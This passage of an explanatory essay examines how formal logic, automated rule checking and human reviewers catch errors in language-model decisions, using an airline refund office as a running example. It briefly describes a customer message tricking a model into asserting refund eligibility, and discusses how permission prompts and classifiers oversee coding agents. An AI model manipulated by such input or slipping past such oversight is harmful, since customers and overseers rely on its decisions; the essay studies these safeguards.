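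The sentence "Every student read a book", for instance, has two readings:

```
∀y (Student(y) → ∃x (Book(x) ∧ Read(y, x)))
∃x (Book(x) ∧ ∀y (Student(y) → Read(y, x)))
```

Under the first interpretation, the students may have read different books, while under the second they all read the same one. FOL-Proof certifies a formula that is equivalent to either. It rejects a formula only if a completed search finds no matching interpretation that it can express in logic. If the search is incomplete or the solver cannot decide, it abstains.

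The method does very well on the kind of text it was built for. Clark and Katz tested it on 2,000 long sentences, each paired with either a correct formula or one with a planted error. It made no mistakes, while the best language-model judge was right 74.4% of the time. On formulas that language models had written for four test sets, the method agreed with the reference answers in 99.7% to 100% of cases.

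Some of this success is due to how the tests were set up. The competing judges were small open models, so the comparison is little evidence of how the best models of 2026 would perform. Clark and Katz also adapted FOL-Proof to the conventions of each subject area, and in two of the tests with planted errors they used only sentences it could already certify. The system handles a controlled part of English that would often exclude a customer's hurried e-mail.

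Abstention also leaves more questions unanswered when an answer depends on several sentences, because one uncertified premise blocks the whole question. On ProofWriter, a standard set of reasoning problems, requiring certificates for everything produced no wrong answers but left about three quarters of the questions unanswered. Using the first translation that ran, without any check, answered 76.5% of all questions correctly, but about 15% of the answers it gave were wrong.

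Five of FOL-Proof's few disputed approvals came from sentences like "Some fares are not refundable", where it certified the reading that no fare is refundable. The grammar permits that reading, though English speakers seldom intend it. A person who knows the airline sells refundable tickets would reject it immediately.

Automatic repair has a similar weakness. When Clark and Katz told a model only to try again, it fixed 4.8% of 500 rejected translations within three attempts. A short diagnosis raised this to 22.8%, and showing the model some acceptable formulas raised it to 62.6%. But the system chose to show formulas close to the model's original mistake, so a repaired translation could express a permitted reading that the writer did not intend.

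### Limiting what a model may assert

A designer can also reduce the harm from mistranslation by restricting what the language model may write. Li and colleagues propose CPUNeSy, a system that puts a gate between the model and the solver's premises. The gate lets the model add basic facts, such as "the airline cancelled the flight", but not conclusions that the rules are supposed to derive, such as "the passenger qualifies for a refund". If a passenger's message tricks the model into writing that she qualifies, the gate rejects the statement. Any accepted proof that she qualifies must therefore use at least one rule.

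Basic facts can still be false, so CPUNeSy adds two checks. Two runs of the model must lead to the same answer, and in the contract test a language model then compares the relevant facts with the source text again. If either check fails, the system withholds its answer.

Li and colleagues tested the parts separately to see what each contributes. On 240 legal questions that required two to four steps of reasoning, ordinary step-by-step prompting got 84.6% right. A model that extracted the facts once and left the reasoning to a solver got 98.8%. Full CPUNeSy got 97.1%: it answered 233 questions, all correctly, and withheld answers to the other seven. The solver accounts for nearly all of the improvement. In these runs, the model was only instructed to stay within the permitted facts. They tested the enforced gate later, on recorded outputs.

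On contracts, the recheck removed 63 of DeepSeek's 252 wrong answers, but also 51 right ones. With Seed, it removed more right answers (14) than wrong ones (8 of 128). A language model that rechecks a fact may misread the source in the same way as the model that extracted it.

### Checking one claim at a time

Early systems such as Logic-LM (2023) translated a whole problem in one step, so a mistake in translating any clue could ruin the result. *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead has the language model state one small claim at a time, such as "Alice's pet is a cat". A program compares each claim with everything it has accepted so far. If the claim contradicts any of this, the program rejects it and explains the contradiction to the model. Otherwise, it accepts the claim and works out what else follows, for example that nobody else has the cat. In a second version, the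 program also suggests which unknown to tackle next.

With Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the basic version solved 12 of 14 logic puzzles and the version with suggestions solved all 14. On 35 puzzles from a public collection, the two versions scored 80% and 97%. Ordinary step-by-step prompting solved none in either set, but that result may be unreliable because a fault in reading the answers had produced similar zeros for a larger model. In a further test on six puzzles, the model solved all of them with suggestions alone and 72% with consistency checks alone, so much of the benefit came from telling the model where to look.

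The consistency check is also a weak test of translation, because an invented claim can fit everything accepted so far. If the assistant writes "the airline cancelled the flight", the program would accept it because nothing in the Lisbon customer's message contradicts it. The program would reject the claim if it had already loaded a flight record showing that the flight left on time. The errors the check can catch therefore depend on the reliable facts it starts with.

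### Which translations still need a human eye

A person should check a premise when an error in it would change the outcome and no reliable record can settle it. To help find such premises, the solver can run the rules once with the premise "the airline cancelled the flight" and once with its opposite. If the verdict stays the same, nobody needs to check that premise. If the verdict changes, the assistant can look in the flight records, and a clerk needs to check only what the records don't settle, such as which of two people "she" refers to. This test can also expose a mistake that all the translators make, because it does not rely on disagreement between them.

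Comparing translations cannot reveal something that every translator left out, so the clerk still needs to see the untranslated parts of the message. Facts that arrive in a fixed form need much less attention. If a customer ticks "the airline cancelled" on a web page, her answer needs no translation, though it may still be a lie.

Rules should meet a stricter standard, because the airline applies each of them to many customers. Someone who knows the policy should compare every rule with its source, even when several models agree on the wording. Besides pronouns and distant exceptions, An and colleagues list numerical tables, cross-references, unstated assumptions and unstated time limits as sources of software error, and all of these are common in refund policies.

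## Whether the formal rules say what they should

Comparing each formal rule with its source document catches rules that misstate the document, but not other faults. The rules may leave out something that matters, even if every rule matches a sentence in the document. The policy itself may also be wrong or unlawful, in which case accurate rules apply a bad policy to everyone.

| Fault | In the refund office | What a reviewer has to compare |
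|---|---|---|
| Misstatement | The policy allows claims for 30 days, but the rule allows 20 | The rule with the policy's text |
| Omission | No variable records whether a hospital letter is genuine | The rules with the cases customers actually bring |
| Bad policy | The airline refuses refunds that the law requires | The policy with the law and with its own purpose |

A solver can detect such a fault only if it makes the rules contradict each other, and most faults don't.

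### Rules that misstate the policy

Small misstatements can survive even a deliberate correction. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives the example of a rule that grants parental leave to all full-time employees, although the source document requires "12+ months" of service. The corrected rule, in simpler notation, is:

```
full-time ∧ months of service > 12 → eligible for parental leave
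```

An employee with exactly 12 months of service meets the document's requirement but fails the formal rule, which should use "≥" instead of ">". Tests with 8 or 18 months of service would not expose the mistake, so a reviewer needs to test exactly 12 months.

Software that infers rules from records can also confuse what customers did with what they are allowed to do. In *Veritas* (2026), an AI agent wrote a verifier for an airline task without seeing the airline's policy. The policy gives silver members one free checked bag per passenger in basic economy. The agent saw that the stored basic-economy bookings had no bags and concluded that the free allowance was zero. A verifier with that rule would reject a booking that correctly included the free bag.

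A formal proof does not necessarily reveal a mistake in the formal rule itself. *interwhen* (2026) uses Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to enforce a shop's rule that refunds go to the original payment method or a gift card. The system has a formal statement of the rule and a short program that applies it, and accepts the program only with a proof that the two always agree. This catches errors in the program, but if the formal statement left out gift cards, a program with the same omission would pass.

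In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett check the formal statement itself. Their system translates a law into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A formal tool tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they differ, the system looks for the step that went wrong and tries to repair it. Amrollahi and colleagues tested the system on Texas laws about transport and about parks and wildlife.

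Agreement between the two formulas is some evidence of a faithful translation, but both can omit the same exception in the law. If the first formula omits it, the English version made from that formula will probably omit it too, and so will the second formula, which is made from the English. A reviewer who compares the formula with the original law has a better chance of noticing the omission.

### When the policy's meaning is unclear

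Sometimes the document does not settle what the rule should be. An and colleagues found several such gaps when they turned Ryanair's refund policy into logic. One clause says that passengers may be entitled to a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours. Elsewhere, the document makes clear that certain refunds are only for passengers who did not travel, but this clause does not mention travel. It could mean either of these, leaving aside the word "may":

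```
delay ≥ 5 hours → refund due
delay ≥ 5 hours ∧ ¬passenger travelled → refund due
```

A passenger who waited six hours and then took the flight would get her fare back under the first rule but not under the second. Another gap was a death on the day of travel, since the policy was clear only about deaths before that day.

The conflict between the general refusal and the rule on denied boarding was easier to resolve. The checker could not determine which rule should take precedence, since deleting either would have made the set consistent. But the document listed denied boarding among its special cases, so a reader could see that the denied boarding rule should take precedence.

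No similar clue settles the five-hour clause. The November 2025 version of An and colleagues' paper concludes that "only humans with authority" can say definitively what a policy's authors intended. The later version drops that sentence but still says that only subject matter experts can resolve many ambiguities. But an expert may lack that authority. An experienced clerk may know how colleagues usually handle a six-hour delay without having the power to commit the airline to that reading.

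Even the airline's managers are not entirely free to choose, because the European Union's 2004 regulation on air passengers' rights also provides for reimbursement after a five-hour delay, mainly for parts of the journey the passenger did not make. Whoever vets the rules should therefore send this question to the legal department instead of picking the formula that looks more natural.

### Rules that leave something out

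AWS's example of the student with a fake doctor's note shows how a rule can match its source and still approve the wrong case. The school's rule might be:

```
has doctor's note → may submit homework late
```

The model translates "has a doctor's note" but not "fake", because the policy has no variable for "fake". AWS warns that a valid verdict covers only the parts of a text that the policy's variables capture.

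The school could add a condition:

```
has doctor's note ∧ note is genuine → may submit homework late
```

With the new variable, the student's claim no longer follows from the rules. But an honest student who only says she has a note also gets an undetermined verdict, because nobody has established that the note is genuine. The variable can't detect forgeries, so the school has to decide who checks the notes and whether late homework justifies a call to the doctor.

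The effect of an omission depends on which rule or condition is missing. Suppose an airline pays a claim only on a valid verdict. If its formal rules leave out refunds after a bereavement, those claims come back undetermined and a clerk can look at them. But claims with forged hospital letters come back valid and are paid without review if the rules omit the condition that the letter must be genuine. A reviewer with limited time should therefore look first for missing conditions in the rules that release money.

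AWS offers a "fidelity report" that helps find omissions by breaking the source document into separate statements and showing how many rules rest on each. According to AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy*, a statement with no rules or variables may be something the software missed, and a rule with no supporting statement may be something it inferred. The people who wrote the document can use the report without reading any logic. But if the policy never mentions forged letters, the report won't show that omission, so the airline also needs to ask its fraud investigators what customers have tried before.

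#### Discretion that disappears

AWS lists "Refunds are handled on a case-by-case basis" as a poor sentence for extracting rules. Its good example requires customers to request a refund within 30 days of purchase and return items in their original packaging. An airline preparing its policy for the software might be tempted to replace case-by-case language with fixed conditions like these.

That would make the policy easier to check, but it would also change it. A clerk could no longer help a customer on day 31. AWS also suggests using a language model to rewrite complicated documents as if-then rules before uploading them, and advises comparing the result with the original. Reviewers should look for words such as "normally" and "at our discretion", which the rewrite may have dropped.

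The airline could keep its discretion by adding a variable for "a clerk has approved an exception", as long as only a clerk can set it. The solver would then apply the ordinary rules and leave exceptional cases to people.

### What vetting achieved for one airline

An and colleagues also measured whether human vetting improved the Ryanair rules by comparing the software's draft with a version that people had revised using AWS's tools. The revision took several person-hours. Ambiguous verdicts and failed translations usually meant that a variable needed revision, while "impossible" verdicts consistently indicated conflicting rules.

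The 62 test items were sentences copied from the policy, questions and answers that a language model generated, and questions and answers from three people. The researchers decided by hand which verdict each item should receive.

| | Before vetting | After vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved, out of 44 | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong answers approved, out of 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Soundness score | 96.8% | 100% |
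| Recall | 25.0% | 45.5% |
| Precision | 84.6% | 100% |

The soundness score rose because the revised rules avoided just two wrong approvals. Twenty approvals without an error are also weak evidence that the rules never approve wrongly. If 14% of approvals were wrong, 20 correct ones in a row would still happen about 5% of the time.

The people revising the rules also saw some of the test results as they worked. About a third of the tests, roughly 20, were not used in vetting, but An and colleagues do not report separate results for them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fitting the rules to questions the revisers had already seen.

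The gain in recall is larger, with nine more correct approvals. This would save clerks some work, but the vetted rules still failed to approve 24 of the 44 correct answers. The later version of the paper moves the study and its figures to an appendix.

Peer and Stabinger's gains from correcting travel-insurance rules suggest the same thing. In both studies, the researchers tested their own system on a small scale. Vetting probably helps, but neither study shows how well an airline's own staff would do it.

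### Whether people can read formal rules

Vetting depends on people understanding what the rules imply, and experiments give reason to doubt that they do. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check rules for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were in signal temporal logic, which can express requirements over time, such as "reach the flag within 20 steps and never touch an opponent". Only some participants already knew formal methods.

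According to MIT News, participants had to decide whether a robot that followed the rules exactly would always win. They saw the rules as raw formulas, as text closer to ordinary language, or as decision trees. Their average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would give about 50%.

According to IndiaAI, people trained in formal specifications did only slightly better than the others but were much more confident, whether they were right or wrong. Participants in general tended to trust the specifications and overlooked ways the robot could lose. This is worrying because a reviewer with the same habit could miss faulty refund rules.

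*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by a team that included Siu, tested whether active learning, in which people practise instead of only reading, would improve results. Average accuracy was 65%, and active learning made no significant difference. No independent team has yet confirmed either result, and Siu's team did not present its figures as an estimate of how well professionals check real robots.

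Refund rules are also easier to review in one respect, because a reviewer can compare one rule with one sentence, whereas Siu's participants had to work out whether a whole set of rules guaranteed a win. Noticing that "> 12" doesn't match "12+ months" requires attention but little logic. But working out what 30 rules jointly imply for a passenger who missed a connection is much closer to Siu's robot task.

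AWS's solver generates example situations, which should make that harder job easier because the reviewer judges an example instead of having to work one out. The robot experiments did not test this.

Engineers face the same problem with safety-critical systems. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues report that language models often write incorrect specifications, which then need extensive validation. Their tool, ARTEMIS, has a model put each requirement into structured English before translating it into temporal logic. The structured English is easier for reviewers to read than the logic, but the robot experiment is a reason not to assume that they will understand it.

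#### Too many rules to read

Carefully reading the formal rules takes a long time when the policy is long. An and colleagues ran their software on a 274-page document and got 1,467 rules, 1,968 variables and 600 data types. Reading each rule once, at two minutes per rule, would take about 49 hours.

That reading would cover each rule only on its own. The 1,467 rules form more than a million pairs, and an exception on page 240 may modify a rule on page 12. A solver can search for contradictions among the rules, but it cannot find an exception that the software never extracted. AWS also limits each source document to 50,000 characters, so a company would have to split a handbook of this length into many parts and merge the results.

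AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) announced links from rules to their sources. These links save time searching for the right passage, but someone still has to read it. An airline may do better to automate only its refund policy at first and to have two people independently review the rules that can release large sums.

### When software proposes the corrections

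The tools that AWS announced on 23 June 2026 reduce this work by having software correct the rules too. A company supplies its rules, one or more source documents and at least one test. The software proposes a change and simulates its effect on the tests. If they still fail, it can try again several times before a person sees anything.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* says that a person approves every change. A review screen lists the rules that the software would add, edit or delete, and shows each test's result before and after the changes. The person can accept or discard them. Accepting them changes only a draft, and the customer has to create a numbered version before using the new rules in production.

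This is a real approval gate for someone working in AWS's web console. But a company can also run the process from its own programs, where one command returns a proposed set of rules and another saves it. A developer could write a script that sends the second command automatically, so whether a person approves the change depends on the company's own procedures.

AWS's own example shows what a reviewer might miss. A company's rules wrongly say that a part-time employee with eight months of service qualifies for parental leave, and one of four tests fails. The software proposes two changes, here in simpler notation:

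```
deleted:  months of service ≥ 6 → eligible
added:    part-time → ¬eligible
```

All four tests now pass, and AWS instructs the user to accept the change. But the deleted rule granted people leave. Unless another rule does the same, the checker can no longer prove that a full-time employee with eight months of service qualifies, and her case would become undetermined.

The software could not simply add the second rule and keep the first. A part-time employee with eight months of service would then both qualify and not qualify. A better repair would add the exclusion and narrow the original rule:

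```
months of service ≥ 6 ∧ ¬part-time → eligible
part-time → ¬eligible
```

A single test of an eligible full-time employee would have exposed the problem. The reviewer could also have spotted it by reading the deleted rule in the list of changes (the diff), but AWS advises users to "trust Test results over the diff". That advice is reasonable when the tests cover the policy well, but with four tests, the diff is more informative than the test results.

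AWS warns that software trying to get tests to pass can make a rule less faithful to its source. It recommends comparing fidelity reports before and after each change, and treating a lower accuracy score as a reason to reject the change. In the parental leave example, a new report might have flagged the missing entitlement, but users see that report only after they have accepted the change into the draft.

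Tests can contain the same errors as the rules they check. AWS also offers to generate test questions and answers from the source document. If its software misinterprets a clause the same way in both the rule and the test, the faulty rule will pass. At least some tests should therefore come from staff who know the policy and have not seen the generated rules.

*SCOPE* (2026), which compiles written policies into programs, uses a similar correction process. The language model receives the examples that the current version got wrong separately from those it got right, and is instructed not to make any fix that would break a right one. It is also instructed to prefer a narrow change when overall accuracy is high. This protects the cases in the examples, but a fix can still break a case outside them.

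### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Mathematicians face the same difficulty, even though their language is far more precise than an airline's. Lean can check every step in the proof of a formal statement, but someone still has to decide whether that statement expresses the intended problem.

Subtraction is a simple example. Lean's natural numbers cannot be negative, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that a is at least b, and someone writes this as "a − b ≥ 0". The formal version is true for every a and b, so a program can write a proof that Lean would correctly accept without solving the original problem.

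Such mismatches have affected miniF2F, a standard test of AI systems made up of 488 problems, many of them from mathematics competitions. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh found discrepancies between the ordinary and formal versions of more than half of the problems. Some formal versions were simpler than the originals, so a system could get credit for proving something easier. The researchers then published a corrected set.

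An error can also come from the original question. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for number 124 on a public list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mathematicians soon noticed that Erdős had left out an important condition in some of the papers where he posed it. The proof was correct, but it settled the easier version without that condition.

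Mathematicians can usually find these errors because they can study one statement at length and often know what makes the problem hard. If a theorem is suspiciously easy to prove, they reread the statement. A refund checker gives no comparable warning when a rule is too generous, because it keeps marking claims as valid.

### When the policy itself is unlawful

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no language model, a computer correctly applied a bad rule. From 2015, the government compared the annual income the tax office had recorded for people with the income they had reported while receiving welfare benefits. If the two did not match and the person supplied no other evidence, the system divided the annual income evenly across the year's fortnights and calculated a debt.

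But entitlement depended on what people had earned in each fortnight. A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and receive benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income while unemployed. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights, so the system would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits and send her a demand to repay money she had been entitled to.

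Before automation, staff investigated many mismatches themselves, for example by asking employers for pay records. Automation let the government pursue far more people, who were left to disprove the debts. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from roughly 381,000 of them.

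Officials had asked for averaging, so comparing the program with its instructions would not have revealed the fault. A few concrete examples might have revealed it, because anyone who knew the law could have seen that the woman above owed nothing. However, the Royal Commission into the scheme found in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the proposal did not fit the legislation, and officials went ahead anyway.

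A policy needs legal review before anyone translates it into rules, and the reviewer needs the power to stop the project. For a refund office, a lawyer should compare the policy with passengers' legal rights and check it again whenever the law changes. The vetting team can then use the approved text as its standard.

### Harms that nobody has specified

A more general objection is that people cannot write down everything that might go wrong. Andrew Dickson developed this objection in his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that a proof applies to a mathematical model of the world and that nobody can model people, other living things and their surroundings in enough detail to prove that an AI system will not harm them. Even a good model would need accurate information about the starting conditions, which is often impossible to collect.

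The difficulty of writing formal rules that cover every harm is a serious problem for ambitious proposals such as Guaranteed Safe AI, which would prove limits on the harm a system can do in the physical world. The same problem applies on a small scale to refunds. An airline can write a rule about cancelled flights, but it cannot list every way a correct refusal might hurt a customer. For example, no refund variable covers the complaint of the woman who missed a funeral.

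Supporters of formal checking can reply that many useful properties are much narrower than "causes no harm". An airline might require that:

- the total refunded on a booking never exceeds the fare;
- the payment goes to the original card;
- no payment goes out while a fraud investigation is open.

The airline can define each of these using its own records, without a model of human life, and a program can check them before every payment. Together they would prevent some expensive mistakes, including the four €60 payments that each pass a €200 limit but add up to €240.

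The reply works as long as nobody treats these three properties as a definition of a good decision, because a payment can satisfy all of them and still go to a customer who lied about her illness.

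## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

A clerk who reviews payments can make up for a faulty rule or a bad translation only if she notices the error. Her catch rate is the share of errors she stops. In the earlier example of $2,000 refunds, where 2% are wrong and each review costs $8, review saves money only if her catch rate is above 20%.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge doubted that people could monitor automated systems well. She pointed out that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check that it is working. She also observed that operators lose practice as machines take over. Vigilance research had found that even motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour when little is happening. When a computer applies rules faster than anyone can follow, the operator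 can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

### How clinicians respond to drug alerts

Hospitals provide the closest parallel for symbolic output, because their prescribing software has applied explicit rules for decades. A typical rule triggers an alert when a doctor prescribes a penicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. The doctor then changes the order or overrides the alert, often picking a reason from a menu. In a refund office, a clerk would do the equivalent of overriding an alert by releasing a payment that the checker had flagged.

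In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which average alert override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Pharmacists and physicians who checked the overrides against patients' records and published guidelines judged 29.4% to 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study and the type of alert. Doctors often explained that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble, a fact that a simple rule can miss.

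An override rate does not show whether the overrides were appropriate. In one outpatient study in the review, clinicians overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 78.0% of alerts about kidney function, but assessors considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides. Five of the 23 studies in the review also measured harm, and all five reported more adverse drug effects from inappropriate overrides.

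Other hospital records show similarly high override rates. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of the about 4.4 million alerts their software produced and gave no reason for 37.7%. Inpatient orders set off 323 alerts for every 100 medications.

Most alerts may not deserve a response. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, researchers read the medical records behind 382 alerts and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. They chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts among all alerts is probably higher.

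#### Fewer and firmer alerts

Poly and colleagues suggest first revising alerts about duplicate drugs, allergies and the hospital's list of preferred drugs, because doctors were often right to override them. Ranking alerts by severity also seems to help. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same rules about drug interactions. At the hospital that interrupted doctors for every interaction, doctors accepted 10% of the alerts. At the other, which showed mild warnings without interrupting and blocked the most dangerous combinations, they accepted 29%. The hospitals were not randomly assigned to the two designs, so they may have differed in other ways.

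Blocking orders outright can delay necessary treatment. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) ran a randomized trial of a block, almost impossible to override, on prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a particular antibiotic. Doctors dropped the combination in 57.2% of cases with the block and 13.5% with the usual procedure. The researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. A refund office that adds a strict block should therefore also give clerks a quick way to get justified exceptions approved.

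### How people respond to advice from a neural system

A wrong drug alert usually wastes a few seconds, but a language model can produce a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that tested this risk in the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were physicians registered in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

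The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. Reading the advice was optional, and about 70% of the participants read it, according to NEJM Clinician.

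The trial has no group that worked without a model, so part of the gap may come from correct advice helping people. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did have a baseline without a model. Wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy below that baseline, so the advice misled people.

Experience offers some protection. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

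| Radiologists | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In this study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, a far higher error rate than in most working systems, and the radiologists were not treating patients. Even so, the very experienced group corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions.

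A large pathology trial looks much more reassuring, but its low rate of harm owes more to the model's accuracy than to the pathologists' ability to catch its mistakes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 AI-assisted observations by pathologists, of which only 12 (0.2%) met its strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. However, the model was wrong in only 120 observations, so harm by this definition occurred in 10% of the cases where the model was wrong. The definition may also exclude cases that the pathologist would have got wrong anyway.

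### Approval prompts in coding agents

Programmers who use AI agents get permission prompts all day and rarely refuse them. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier article. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which shows that they are willing to refuse it. The gap does not prove that users read plans carefully and ignore prompts, because a plan gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

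Many users also turn the prompts off. In the same 2026 data, 62% had at some point bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that users oversee Claude Code differently as they gain experience. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, new users auto-approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to be moving from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when needed. Anthropic interprets this as growing trust, but notes that some users may just be replacing default settings they never liked. The interruption rate doesn't measure how many of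 the agent's errors users caught.

#### What an approval rate leaves out

A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless, because most requests may be harmless. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, for an approval rate of 99%. A reviewer who refused 3% of requests at random would have a lower approval rate, 97%, but would stop only 0.3 of the 10 dangerous requests on average.

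To measure a reviewer's accuracy properly, an employer needs both the catch rate, which is the share of bad requests the reviewer refuses, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of good requests the reviewer refuses. Both require knowing which requests were bad, which the employer can find out by auditing a random sample or by planting bad requests. Planting is easier when errors are rare, but a small test gives only a rough estimate for any individual. If a clerk catches 10 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere between 27% and 73%.

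The 13.6% catch rate mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary prompt. Testers caught about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

The results also suggest that these testers would have added little as a second check. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, and the testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed. Using both would have stopped 943, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

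The testers were working on someone else's code, so they had less reason to be careful than a clerk serving a real customer. Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. These figures are harder to interpret than the test results because users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

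Even careful code reviewers might do poorly on permission prompts. A command can delete a file or send data elsewhere without leaving a trace in the finished code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that research has mostly studied code review and permission prompts separately, so little is known about whether the same developers are careful at both.

### When adding a person makes results worse

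Review can also reduce accuracy, because people sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, is the largest survey of this problem. It compiles 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. An effect size is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores.

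On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, though the loss was fairly small (effect size −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination still outperformed people working alone, so an employer who compares assisted staff only with unassisted staff will see an improvement and may never learn that the AI alone would have done better.

Combining people and AI produced a gain when people outperformed the AI (0.46) and a loss when the AI was better (−0.54). In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who know a subject well are better at telling when to overrule the AI.

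The terms from the earlier review rule explain the loss. With p as the system's error rate, c as the reviewer's catch rate and f as the share of right answers that she spoils, her review improves accuracy only if

p × c > (1 − p) × f, which means **c ÷ f > (1 − p) ÷ p**.

If the system is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer improves its accuracy only if she is more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong. At an error rate of 2%, she must be more than 49 times as likely. As the system improves, a reviewer with the same skill becomes more likely to reduce its accuracy.

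#### An example with 46 physicians

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the physicians saw the answer from CORA, a language model that retrieves and cites medical sources, and could change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

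The paper's counts make it possible to work out what happened in each situation:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **736** | **608 (82.6%)** |

CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). The physicians did much better with its help than without it, but would have done better still by accepting every answer. They ended up right in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong (34%) and wrong in 67 of the 644 where it was right (10%). Because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong, the physicians needed to be seven times as likely to correct an error as to overturn a right answer to match CORA's accuracy, and they were only about three times as likely.

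Medical Economics describes a similar result from a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

A refund office may still have reason to keep its clerks. The experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' survey date from 2020 to 2023, and in most of them people and machines had the same information. A clerk can call a hospital or look up a flight, and so may catch errors that the system cannot detect. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, but an airline may accept several needless delays to prevent one large fraudulent payment.

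### When oversight lends approval to a bad system

A rule that requires human reviewers can do harm if they often fail, as Ben Green argues about government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight of algorithms and found that these policies rely on people for tasks that research suggests people cannot do reliably, such as judging when to override an algorithm.

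Green concludes that these policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency that might otherwise have to abandon an unreliable algorithm can promise that an official will check each decision. The promise reassures the public and the agency's managers, and the algorithm goes into use with its faults uncorrected. In a refund office, a manager might accept a checker with badly tested rules because "a clerk sees everything anyway". If the clerk catches 5% of the airline's errors, the other 95% still go through.

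Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. The equivalent for an airline would be to run a trial measuring what share of the errors its clerks catch before counting their review as a safeguard.

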